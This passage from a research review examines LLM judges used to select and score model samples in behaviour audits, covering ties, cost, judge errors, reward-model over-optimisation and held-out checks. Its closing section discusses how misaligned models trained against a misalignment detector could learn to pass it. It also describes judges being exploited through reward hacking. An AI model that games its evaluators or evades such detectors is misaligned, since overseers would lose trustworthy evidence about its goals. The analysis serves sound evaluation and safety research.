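Landesberg then adjusted each judge's scores by fitting a curve that mapped them to the reference scores without changing their order. This improved the overall correlation by about 23% on average, but recovery barely changed (−0.3 percentage points) because best-of-N depends only on the order.

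For these five judges, the within-prompt correlation is close to the share of the gain recovered, as the r × m_N formula predicts, but there are exceptions. GPT-4.1-nano, a very cheap judge, had a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 with GPT-5.2's scores but recovered only 2% of the gain. GPT-4.1-mini also had a correlation of 0.29 and recovered 2.2% in a pilot with four fresh samples per prompt from a single model, a setup closer to a search for a behaviour. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so that result could be chance. It seems safer to measure recovery directly on a small labelled pool than to infer it from a correlation.

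### Scoring samples one at a time or in pairs

Much of GPT-5's difficulty came from ties. It could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different scores, and it gave two replies to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. On 99% of prompts, at least two replies tied for the top score, so the final choice was partly random.

Pairwise judging avoids most ties by asking which of two replies is better. Landesberg tested it on 7,000 pairs with the same judge, which could still declare a tie. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery in this best-of-2 test rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. GPT-5 had given equal scores to both replies in 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. When it compared those replies directly, it nearly always chose one, and its choices were correct 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could evidently tell many of these replies apart even though it had scored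 them equally.

The 61.2% is somewhat too high as an estimate for similar replies, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful reply. In a stricter test with four replies per prompt, individual scoring instead did better than pairwise comparison. With GPT-4.1-mini, recovery was 26.2% for individual scores and 12.3% for comparisons of all six possible pairs, which used 2.4 times as many tokens. With GPT-5, recovery was 79.8% for individual scores and 68.6% for pairs.

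These best-of-4 tests are weak evidence because they used only 100 prompts for GPT-4.1-mini and 40 for GPT-5, and the 79.8% recovery is almost four times what GPT-5 achieved with individual scores on 5,000 prompts. It is unclear whether pairwise judging is better with more than two samples.

Averaging several scores for each reply is another way to break ties. With five scores per reply, the share of prompts with a tie at the top fell from 99% to 29%, and accuracy on 500 prompts rose from 48.4% to 51.4%. Landesberg also simulated a version that scores every reply once and rescores only the top two when they are close. It kept most of this small improvement, reaching 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 judge calls per prompt instead of 20.

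### What pairwise judging costs

A knockout among N samples takes N − 1 comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one sample. Judges may favour a sample because of its position in the prompt. The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, with the order swapped the second time, which doubles the total to 2(N − 1).

Each comparison also requires reading two samples. If a sample has L tokens, the instructions I and the judge's written reasoning R, then

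tokens for individual scores = N × (L + I + R),

tokens for a knockout in both orders = 2(N − 1) × (2L + I + R).

The table applies these formulas to 100 samples of 500 tokens, with 300 tokens of instructions and no written reasoning.

| Method | Judge calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Score each sample once | 100 | 80,000 |
| Knockout, one order | 99 | 128,700 |
| Knockout, both orders | 198 | 257,400 |
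| Every pair, both orders | 9,900 | 12,870,000 |

A knockout that compares each pair in both orders therefore costs about three times as much as scoring each sample individually. The ratio approaches four for long conversations, where the samples make up nearly all the text. The knockout also takes longer, because each round has to finish before the next starts.

A judge's mistakes add up over the rounds of a knockout. The best of 64 samples has to win six comparisons, so if the judge gets each one right 80% of the time, the best sample wins the knockout only 26% of the time. At 95% accuracy it wins 74% of the time. In real knockouts the judge's accuracy varies by round, because most early opponents are easy to beat and the last few are harder.

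A reasonable compromise is to score every sample once and hold a knockout only among those that tie for the top score. If ten of the 100 samples tie, nine comparisons, each run in both orders, add 23,400 tokens, for a total of 103,400. This works only if the individual scores put the best sample in the top group.

### Choosing among long transcripts

An auditor may have to compare whole conversations, which are longer than single chatbot replies. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges on transcripts and final reports from research agents, models that search for information over many steps and write up what they find. Each of the 472 test pairs contained an original and a copy in which a language model had inserted one flaw, such as a fabricated finding or a wrong value in a search. Two people checked every pair. A judge passed if it gave the original a strictly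 higher score.

The best judge for each kind of flaw passed 45.7% of the pairs for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for final reports. A tie counted as a failure, so these rates can't be compared directly with a coin flip. Qwen3-32B passed none of the reasoning pairs, presumably because one altered step in a long transcript didn't change the score it gave. Some flaws were trivial. One altered report had "admit" instead of "admits", which a judge of overall quality could reasonably ignore.

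Accuracy fell further when the judge had to pick the original from a set with four to seven flawed alternatives. It fell most for transcripts and less for final reports. Wang and colleagues suggest that transcripts are harder because the judge has to keep track of errors spread over many steps in each candidate.

Part of this fall comes from having more candidates. Suppose a judge's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, and it scores an original above a flawed copy 80% of the time. With five flawed copies, it would pick the original only about 51% of the time. Pairwise accuracy is therefore a poor guide to best-of-N accuracy unless adjusted for the number of candidates.

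Showing the judge only the altered step and the steps before it raised GPT-5.4's pass rate on reasoning flaws from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. But an auditor doesn't know in advance which step matters, so the judge would have to examine every step, rereading the earlier ones each time. Some problems, such as a gradual drift away from the question, were also easier to detect in the whole text than in a single passage.

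### Judges on unfamiliar replies

A judge that agrees with people on ordinary replies may fail on replies from safety tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, compared judges' verdicts on harmfulness with 6,642 human-verified labels, using replies from tests that try to make models misbehave. Different models write in different styles, the tests distort the output, and some kinds of harm are much harder to define than others. Together, these problems often brought the judges' performance close to chance, although earlier work had reported high agreement with people.

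The study also found that part of the reported success of many methods it examined came from judge errors rather than harmful replies. Repeated sampling can raise apparent success in the same way, because each additional sample is another chance for a judge error. A selected reply therefore needs a separate check before it is counted as a success.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes a benchmark limited to behaviours that judges can assess more consistently, and a data set designed to expose judges' failures. The limited benchmark makes results more reliable but doesn't help an auditor studying a behaviour it excludes. The best option then is probably to have people label some replies from the model under study. About 200 labels are enough to estimate an accuracy near 80% to within six percentage points, but estimating a low false-positive rate takes many more.

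### Whether cheaper judges are less accurate

Judges differ far more in price than in accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary LLM judges with two decision models. A decision model reads a sample and a list of criteria, then outputs a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. The judges evaluated 5,003 text-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks with human labels.

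Across the main comparisons, the LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models and took 5 to 350 times as long. The table shows percentage accuracy on four of the nine test sets for the three LLM judges and Jev, one of the decision models. The cost and time figures cover all nine sets.

| Judge | Cost relative to Jev | Time in seconds | Chemistry answers | Health advice | Learner essays | Assistant replies |
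|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 1 | 29 | 81.0 | 77.1 | 13.4 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 859 | 77.8 | 70.4 | 14.1 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 325 | 950 | 76.1 | 79.6 | 29.8 | 54.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 66 | 6,298 | 79.2 | 76.4 | 15.0 | 46.8 |

Jev and Perplexity's Decider, the two decision models, were each compared with three LLM judges on nine test sets, making 27 comparisons per model. Jev was significantly better in four and significantly worse in four. Decider was better in eight and worse in five. Many of the remaining comparisons were inconclusive, so they don't show that the judges are equally accurate. But it is hard to justify paying 325 times as much for such an uncertain advantage.

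Jev costs $0.042 per million tokens, so reading 100,000 replies of 500 tokens, each with 300 tokens of instructions, would cost $3.36. As with the small scoring judge for mathematics, there is little reason to screen the replies first at that price.

Matching an LLM judge is sometimes a low standard, though. On the assistant replies, always giving the same answer would have been right 60.0% of the time, more often than any judge in the table and slightly less often than the Decider (63.1%). Rao and Callison-Burch also measured accuracy over whole test sets. They didn't measure how well a decision model picks the best of several samples for one prompt, so it might still be poor at that.

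The two kinds of judge also often make the same mistakes. When Jev was wrong and highly confident, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. If a decision model screened samples for an LLM judge, the judge would therefore probably approve many of the false hits that got through.

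Rao and Callison-Burch tested a related arrangement, in which the decision model keeps its confident verdicts and passes the uncertain ones to an LLM judge. This costs less than sending everything to the LLM judge, but it was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen using the correct answers. Using more expensive LLM judges for the uncertain cases didn't help much either, because they repeated the same errors.

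Choosing which prompts to send to a better judge is also difficult. Landesberg tried sending those where the top two scores were close, but this worked no better than picking prompts at random, because the top scores almost always tied. Asking the original judge for a 95% confidence interval and sending the prompts with the widest intervals achieved 26% of the possible improvement. The intervals were too narrow, containing the reference score only 74% of the time.

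Shared mistakes also mean that agreement between two judges is weak evidence that either is right. On all seven of Rao and Callison-Burch's test sets with graded scores, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. The labels may explain some of this, since noise in them or unwritten conventions among the human raters would produce the same pattern.

A larger judge isn't always more accurate, even within one model family. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested judges on 300 claims with fixed evidence. A judge with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 claims, and one with 27 billion was right on 156. The larger judge answered that there was not enough information on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller one, and it recognised 44 of 105 supported claims, compared with 72. The larger judge may interpret the evidence just as well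 but require more of it before reaching a verdict. That would lower its recall under a fixed threshold but might not harm its ranking of samples.

### Reading a probability instead of a written verdict

An ordinary language model can also work much like a decision model if its score comes from the probabilities of its possible verdicts instead of the verdict it writes. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) calculates the score as

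p(YES) = probability of all "yes" tokens / probability of all "yes" and "no" tokens.

The score uses sums because a model may write "YES", "Yes" or "yes". If these tokens have a total probability of 0.72 and the "no" tokens have 0.18, the score is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.18) = 0.8. Two replies that would tie with a written "yes" might score 0.8 and 0.97, so best-of-N can choose between them.

The method requires access to token probabilities. It also assumes that the judge starts its answer with the verdict. A judge might instead begin with "Both replies" or "The user", and the probabilities at that point reveal little about its conclusion. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) tested a remedy for pairwise judges, which is to read the verdict from the first token when the judge starts with one and to let the judge write a full answer otherwise.

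The judges had to write an answer in only 1,678 of 11,596 comparisons, a reduction of 85.5%. The reduction ranged from 58.9% for the judge setting that started with a verdict least often to 100% for judges that always did. Where a first token replaced a written answer, its verdict differed from the judge's own written verdict in at most 5.5% of pairs. This figure doesn't measure how often either verdict was right.

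Leaving out the judge's written reasoning saves less computation than the drop in output length suggests, because the judge still has to read everything. If a call involves reading 800 tokens and writing 500 tokens of reasoning, leaving out the reasoning saves about 38% of the computation and a much larger share of the waiting time.

Studies disagree about how much written reasoning improves a judge's accuracy. On 300 of Landesberg's prompts, asking the judge to think step by step lowered accuracy from 39% to 35% and increased its output from 6 tokens to 287. In contrast, *STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning improved agreement with people in nine of ten comparisons when judges rated how plausible an event was. Wang and colleagues found mixed effects, with the clearest benefit for strong judges that scored final reports on several criteria. Anyone using a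 judge for a new behaviour should probably test it with and without reasoning on a small labelled set.

Token probabilities can also be poorly calibrated. In Landesberg's pairwise test, they differed from the judge's actual accuracy by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.12 when the judge stated a probability in words. Poor calibration is a problem for rejection sampling but not for best-of-N.

### Improving the judge's instructions

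Better instructions improve a judge with the least extra compute, because they add at most a few hundred tokens to each call. Wang and colleagues compared a single overall mark with separate marks for several criteria, such as relevance and support from evidence. On final reports, separate marks helped all four judges they tested. The largest gain was for Gemini 3.1 Pro judging one passage at a time, with its pass rate rising from 23.2% to 56.9%. An average of several marks can take more values than a single mark, so part of the gain may come from fewer ties.

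Using separate criteria had mixed effects when judges marked transcripts, and some weaker judges did worse. For example, when Qwen3-32B judged single steps, it detected 34.3% of the reasoning flaws with one overall mark and 21.4% with several marks. Giving separate marks is harder, and a weak judge may add more noise than information.

People usually write judging criteria by hand, but in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) had a language model write them from labelled examples. The judge scores transcripts of agents whose success or failure is known, a language model revises the instructions based on the judge's mistakes, and the process repeats. The researchers kept the instructions that led the judge to agree best with a separate set of labels. Each new transcript then takes one judge call, so the only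 extra work is the labelling and the initial search.

Quinn and colleagues were mainly concerned with false passes, where the judge accepts an agent's confident account of a task the agent failed to complete. On customer-service tasks, the new instructions reduced the false-pass rate from 17.3% to 11.5%. This is a reduction of one third, although the paper describes it as roughly half as many false passes. The rates fit nine and six false passes among 52 failed tasks, a difference of only three transcripts. Overall agreement with the true outcomes did not improve significantly (p = 0.248).

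The idea is still worth trying for rare behaviours, but the false-positive rate would have to fall much further. If 1% of samples are hits and the judge has 90% recall, lowering the rate from 17.3% to 11.5% raises precision only from 5% to 7%. Lowering it to 1% would raise precision to 48%.

### A cheap score that misses the meaning

A log-probability measures how expected words are, which may have little to do with the property someone wants to find. Baghel and colleagues tested this with 30 sets of four sentences, each set describing one clearly plausible event, one somewhat plausible, one somewhat implausible and one clearly implausible. In one set, the person catching a soccer ball on a soccer field is a goalie, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina.

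The simplest score was the log-probability of the whole sentence under Qwen3-30B. Ranking the four sentences in each set by this score put 41% of them in the right category, compared with 25% for guessing. A common word such as "doctor" raises the score whatever the doctor is doing, so Baghel and colleagues also tried two other versions. In one, they scored only the words after the person. In the other, they described the event first and then measured how likely the model was to name each person as the one doing it.

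Describing the event first worked best, but was only 48% accurate. Most of the improvement over the simplest score came from the clearly plausible and clearly implausible sentences. All three versions identified only 9 of the 30 somewhat plausible sentences, barely more than guessing would. A referee can easily catch a ball, but few texts mention this, so the model gives that continuation a low probability.

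A reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, used as a judge, agreed with people on the order of the sentences about as well as people agreed with one another. Its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.811, compared with 0.806 between people. The heuristic's failure therefore doesn't seem to come from a lack of knowledge in the model. These figures use a different measure from the 48%, so they don't show exactly how far the heuristic falls behind, but they suggest that asking the model a question uses its knowledge better than reading the probability it assigns to a sentence.

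The judges also had trouble with borderline cases. The best one identified only 57% of the somewhat implausible sentences, which were the ones people disagreed about most. Baghel and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kauf and others, who found that log-probabilities estimated plausibility more reliably than direct questions without examples. That work used older models, and a sentence's probability may be enough to tell an ordinary event from an absurd one. But a search for a subtle behaviour depends on finer distinctions, such as whether a reply that says "I can see how you get 5" accepts the answer or only sympathises with the user.

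## Whether to make the judge's verdict the objective

An auditor can use a judge's verdict to choose among existing samples, to steer a search or train a model, or to report the result. The dispute is mostly about whether to combine these uses, because an error in the verdict causes different problems in each.

A judge that picks among 100 replies can, at worst, choose a poor one that the model had already written. If its verdicts are used to guide a search or train a model, they also influence which replies get written, so the process can produce more and more replies that the judge overrates. If the same judge is then used to evaluate the result, those replies count as successes.

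### The case for judging the behaviour directly

The main argument for maximising a judge's verdict is that it measures the behaviour directly. An auditor who wants replies that accept 18 − 12 = 5 can ask the judge whether a reply does so. A word list covers only the wordings that someone thought of, while a judge can also recognise a reply that invents a rule under which 5 is correct, or one that congratulates the user without repeating the number.

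A written description is also easy to correct. If the first picks include replies that only sympathise with the user, the auditor can add a sentence telling the judge to reject them, whereas a probe would need new labels. This changes what counts as a hit, so the auditor has to have earlier samples judged again before comparing hit rates.

*Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) relies on written descriptions for tasks that have no standard metric. Its system, MADE, breaks a vague goal into separate requirements and has a judge score candidates against them. The paper claims this makes selection stable and effective. The wider evidence is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026) cites training runs in which a judge's rewards improved instruction following, and another in which the judge passed more answers while accuracy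 stagnated.

Choosing a heuristic instead of a judge still means maximising an imperfect score. A heuristic's score usually tracks the truth less closely than a judge's, but its mistakes are easier to foresee. Anyone can work out which replies a search for "you're right" will miss, whereas finding the kinds of reply a judge gets wrong requires testing.

### What a fixed text rewards

Another way to avoid a judge is to choose an exact text and maximise its probability. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, did this in an experiment they call string elicitation. They trained one model, the investigator, to write prompts that make a target model produce a given text. The reward is

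log p(target text | prompt),

the logarithm of the probability that the target model writes exactly that text after the prompt.

This reward needs no judge and no samples, because a single pass through the target model gives the probability, however small it is.

Li and colleagues first trained the investigator to guess the prompt from the target model's reply. They then had it write several prompts for each target text and trained it to prefer those that made the text more probable. In some of these runs, the investigator learned to write mostly "repeat after me" followed by the target text. These prompts earn a high reward because language models readily copy text from their input.

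The running example shows why this is a problem. Suppose the target text is "Yes, 18 − 12 is 5." One prompt describes a pupil whose teacher insists on the answer 5, and the model agrees in 40% of its replies, but its wording varies so much that the exact text has a probability of only 0.1%. Another prompt asks the model to repeat the sentence, which it does 95% of the time. The reward is −6.9 for the first prompt and −0.05 for the second, so the copying prompt wins easily, although the model isn't agreeing with anyone. A judge could tell the difference only if it read the prompt as well as the reply.

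The score therefore rewards one wording, even though the behaviour doesn't require it, and gives no credit to replies that express agreement differently. Li and colleagues made the prompts more varied by repeating the training with a penalty on prompts that earlier investigators would have written. This uncovered other strategies, such as starting a famous quotation for the model to finish. But the reward still counts a single wording of the reply, which is appropriate only if the exact text matters, as with a password that the model must not reveal.

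### Objections about cost and rare behaviour

Model judges take a lot of compute, so the usual remedies are to screen samples first or to train a smaller selector on the judge's scores. Jao and Lampinen found that a linear probe came within a few hundredths of a separate judge in their audits. Such a probe reduces the compute needed for selection, but the objective is still the judge's verdict, with some extra error.

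Suppose the judge has a correlation of 0.7 with the truth and the probe has a correlation of 0.8 with the judge. If the probe's departures from the judge are unrelated to the truth, the probe's correlation with the truth is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Selecting with the probe would then take about 700 samples to get a reply as strong as selecting with the judge gets from 100. This is worthwhile if judge calls are expensive and samples cost little.

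A judge also gives no guidance when hits are so rare that every verdict is "no". The propensity bound provides a smoother reward, and a judge that gives partial credit can help too. But partial credit changes the objective: if the judge awards points for praise, sympathy and hesitation, a gushing reply that still answers 6 may outscore a curt "Yes, 5". It seems safer to use graded scores only for guidance, and to count a reply as a hit only if it passes a strict yes-or-no test.

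Another objection is that a search may find replies that satisfy the judge but the model would almost never write. Xun and colleagues measure this with reverse KL. The problem hardly arises when a judge picks among ordinary samples, since the model wrote them without any search. It becomes serious when the auditor changes the prompt or the model.

The standard remedy is to add the reply's log-probability under the original model to the judge's score. Every additional token lowers this term, so it favors shorter replies. At an average probability of 0.5 per token, a 10-token reply has a log-probability of −6.9 and a 50-token reply −34.7, a difference of 27.7 nats even if both are equally natural. It is therefore fairer to compare replies of similar length.

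### Why the selecting judge overstates the result

The most general objection is that selecting by a judge's score also selects for the judge's errors. The highest-scoring reply is usually both strong and overrated by the judge.

Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with true strength, both are normally distributed, and the judge picks the best of 100 replies. On average, the winning score is 2.51 standard deviations above the judge's mean, but the reply's true strength is only 0.7 × 2.51 ≈ 1.76 standard deviations above average. An auditor who reports the judge's score as the reply's strength therefore overstates it by an average of 0.75 standard deviations. The overstatement grows with the number of samples.

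| Samples | Strength reported by the selecting judge | True strength | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.70 | 1.16 |

The overstatement can be larger still if the score isn't standardised. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a score that equals the true value plus independent noise. The share of a high score that is real, measured from the average, is then

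variance of true strength / (variance of true strength + variance of noise).

If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with true quality, then on average 0.7² = 0.49 of a reply's above-average score reflects real quality. The highest-scoring of 100 replies would score about 3.6 standard deviations of true quality above average, about twice its real value of 1.76.

Pass-or-fail verdicts have the same problem. If an auditor keeps only replies that pass the judge, the collection's pass rate with that judge is 100%. But if true hits are rare among the sampled replies, most of the replies kept may be false positives.

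Selection still helps in these examples, since true strength rises in every row of the table. Gao and colleagues note that this kind of noise alone can never make it fall. Even if the judge is useful for selecting an output, its score for that output is therefore a bad number to report. Over-optimisation is a separate problem that requires a different kind of error, such as consistently overrating one type of reply.

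*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes one such error in judges of code, citing a program that a judge scored 4 out of 5 and a human expert scored 2. The paper argues that such leniency is a consistent error that an optimiser can exploit. An optimiser can exploit it only if it varies between samples, for example if the judge adds a point for a confident tone and so favours confident replies. Adding one point to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, though more samples pass a fixed threshold.

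### Experiments on over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured how far one can select on an imperfect score before true quality falls. They used reward models trained on comparisons between pairs of replies. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgment of true quality. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, 90,000 of which were used to train "proxy" models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected replies by proxy score using best-of-n and measured the quality of those replies with the gold model.

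The gold score followed the formula

gold score = d × (α − β × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The constant α describes the initial benefit of selection, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples to test its predictions, which held up well.

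The formula implies that going slightly past the peak loses little of the gain. If the peak were at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, then 8 nats, or about 8,100 samples, would keep 83% of the best gain. The gain would disappear only at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million samples.

Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Enlarging the sampled model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

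Gao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models on the proxy's score. At the same proxy score, training initially improved true quality less than best-of-n did but eventually reached a higher peak, so training is not always the worse option. However, it can move a model much further from its starting point than selection can. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarisation, training typically reached a KL divergence of around 10 nats from the original model before true quality started to decline.

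A gold model is a substitute for human judgement, so the experiment misses any errors that the gold model shares with the proxies. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and that the experiment also ignores the gap between people's ratings and what they really want. The results may therefore understate over-optimisation in practice.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested best-of-N with up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 prompts. Their theory says that the gain in true quality, in standard deviations, is at most

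√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the fraction of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, stronger selection can't raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information about which replies are better.

More data raises this limit very slowly. If every comparison were relevant, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the limit from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The theory also suggests increasing N roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons, because K grows like ln N.

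The best gain that Aouad and colleagues measured rose roughly with √(ln M), even when random noise changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, though, a formula with ln M fitted almost as well. It is also unclear how to apply the result to a judge that works from a written description, because such a judge has no set of training comparisons for the behaviour.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under conditions it describes as very general, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. If quality rises at first, an auditor can therefore increase the number of samples, N, until quality begins to fall, without missing a higher peak later. This requires a trustworthy measure of quality, which is difficult to obtain.

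### A steep fall, and a repair that doesn't suit audits

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found much larger losses on tasks with known answers. They sampled up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and chose among them using a reward model trained on human preferences. On grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. A program checked the answers, so errors shared by a proxy and a gold model can't explain the result.

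Their remedy, called caution, penalises unusual answers. They trained a small network on typical answers from the same model to predict the reward model's internal activations. The prediction error is small for answers like those in training and larger for unusual ones. The new score is

reward − λ × prediction error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives percentage accuracy at the best number of samples and at 512.

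| Selector | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, best | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the fall on GSM8K and part of it on the other two sets, even though the network was trained only on GSM8K problems. On those two sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best. This suggests that the reward model ranked answers poorly there, so the experiment shows how badly a weak selector can fail but doesn't show how a good judge would perform.

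The remedy doesn't suit a search for rare behaviour. If a model almost always corrects the user, a reply that accepts 18 − 12 = 5 is unusual, so the penalty would lower its rank. Training the network on confirmed hits might avoid this, but it would take many hits. Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random among the top-scoring samples, which limits the damage without penalising unusual replies.

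### When the judge is weak but not exploited

A fall in quality during a judge-guided search doesn't prove that the search exploited the judge. Kim tested this on a task that converts pictures of tables into HTML. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote a first version of each table, judged it, and revised it seven times using the judge's score and list of errors. A program compared every version with the correct table, which the model could not see when writing or judging.

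On 476 financial tables, average similarity to the correct table fell from 0.792 for the first version to 0.772 for the last. A control on 99 of these tables left out the judge's specific criticisms, and the decline was the same size. The decline seems to have come from repeatedly asking the model to improve a table that was often already right.

The judge was also bad at choosing among the eight versions. The version it chose was 0.006 worse than the first version on average, whereas a perfect choice would have been 0.019 better. On 272 tables from other documents, its choices achieved 28% of the possible gain. In both sets, the judge gave the same score to more than a third of the pairs of different versions.

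Kim also tried accepting a revision only if the judge's score rose by a minimum margin, but no margin improved on the first version in both sets. Judges from other model families did no better than a random choice on the financial tables, though Kim tested them on only 75 to 143 tables.

These results come from one narrow task and from judges that weren't trained for it, but they show the value of running the same search without the judge as a control. If quality falls just as much in the control, a better judge won't necessarily fix the problem.

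### Held-out judges and human checks

The simplest way to avoid reporting inflated scores is to use the score from a held-out judge, one not used for selection. Suppose this judge also has a correlation of 0.7 with true strength, and its errors are unrelated to the selecting judge's. If the reply chosen from 100 has a true strength 1.76 standard deviations above average, the held-out judge will score it 0.7 × 1.76 ≈ 1.23 standard deviations above average. Dividing by 0.7 recovers the true value. The auditor can estimate the 0.7 by having people label a random set of samples.

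The correction depends heavily on the two judges' errors being unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the held-out judge's average score rises to 1.87. Dividing by 0.7 then gives 2.67, which is higher than the selecting judge's 2.51. Judges often make the same mistakes, so choosing a different model as the held-out judge doesn't ensure that the errors are unrelated.

One way to check is to have people label some of the selected replies and some random ones, then compare how often the held-out judge passes non-hits in each group. If it wrongly passes 2% of the random non-hits but 20% of the selected ones, the selection is favoring replies that both judges wrongly pass.

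*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of methods for making content more visible in AI-generated answers, recommends using a judge from a different model family than the generator and not telling it which method produced a sample. It also recommends having people check a sample from each category, reporting the judge's false positives and misses separately, and keeping at least one measure that needs no judge. For 18 − 12, that measure could be a program that reads the number in the final answer.

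Human checks take relatively little work because people need to read only the replies the judge selects. If a judge picks the best of 100 replies to each of 100 prompts, people read 100 replies instead of 10,000. Those 100 labels estimate the share of selected replies that are true hits to within about 10 percentage points. Estimating how many hits the judge missed takes many more labels, because people must also read replies it rejected.

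People are not a perfect standard either. Kim cites earlier work in which made-up references and formatting influenced both human and model judges. A search that maximises a judge's score could produce replies that mislead people in the same way, so human labellers should check the claims in replies and not rate them on impression alone.

A held-out judge can also lose its independence gradually. If an auditor tries ten selection methods and reports the one that the held-out judge scores highest, that judge's scores have been used for selection. The resulting bias is usually much smaller than the bias from choosing among thousands of replies, but a final human check on new prompts would avoid it.

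### Whether selection uses up a check

A more fundamental objection is that a check can't serve as both a target and a test. If every surviving sample has passed the check, passing it again provides no new evidence. The 2025 Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that the damage depends on how the check influences the result.

In the post's example, only 10% of ways of training an AI produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The post predicts that if developers penalise a model during training for failing the test, misaligned models will learn to pass it. A model that passes would then have only a 10% chance of being aligned.

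If developers instead train models without the test and discard those that fail, the chance rises to 50%. This follows from Bayes' rule:

odds after passing = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models).

Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by the ratio of 9 makes them even. About 18% of models pass, so you would train between five and six models on average to get one that passes.

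The post compares this to finding a French speaker by asking people in the street to translate a sentence. The first person who can do it probably speaks French. But if a poster announces the sentence and a large prize in advance, anyone can look up the translation, so a correct answer is no longer good evidence that someone speaks French.

By this argument, rejection sampling with a fixed judge doesn't make the judge less accurate, because the share of hits among the replies that pass is the same however many replies the auditor draws. Best-of-N is less safe because it picks the reply with the most extreme score rather than any reply that passes, and the judge's errors may be more common at extreme scores.

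A comment on the post criticizes its example for assuming that each training method succeeds or fails independently. If alignment is easy, most methods may work, and if it is hard, perhaps none will. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none do. Developers who keep trying will then always end up with a model that passes, but it will be aligned only 10% of the time.

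The same thing can happen when an auditor samples replies to a single prompt until one passes the judge. If the model never accepts the user's claim, the search still ends with a pass, but that pass is a false positive. A judge with a 1% false-positive rate would produce one after about 100 samples on average. The auditor should therefore report the number of samples along with the reply.

The best defence of using the check in training also follows from Bayes' rule, and another commenter makes a version of it. Training on a check may make it less informative, but may also produce more aligned models. In the post's example, if training made the check useless but raised the share of aligned models to 60%, the final model would have a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% from discarding failures. Training on the check is better whenever it raises the share above 50%, even if every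 model then passes. Neither side tests its assumption about how training would change that share, so the question remains open until someone measures it.

A second, independent check of the same accuracy makes both strategies much better. Discarding models that fail either check gives a 90% chance of alignment but requires training about 11 models. If training on one check again raises the share of aligned models to 60%, discarding models that fail the other gives a 93% chance and requires training fewer than two models on average. But if training on the first check also teaches misaligned models to pass the second, the chance stays at 60%.
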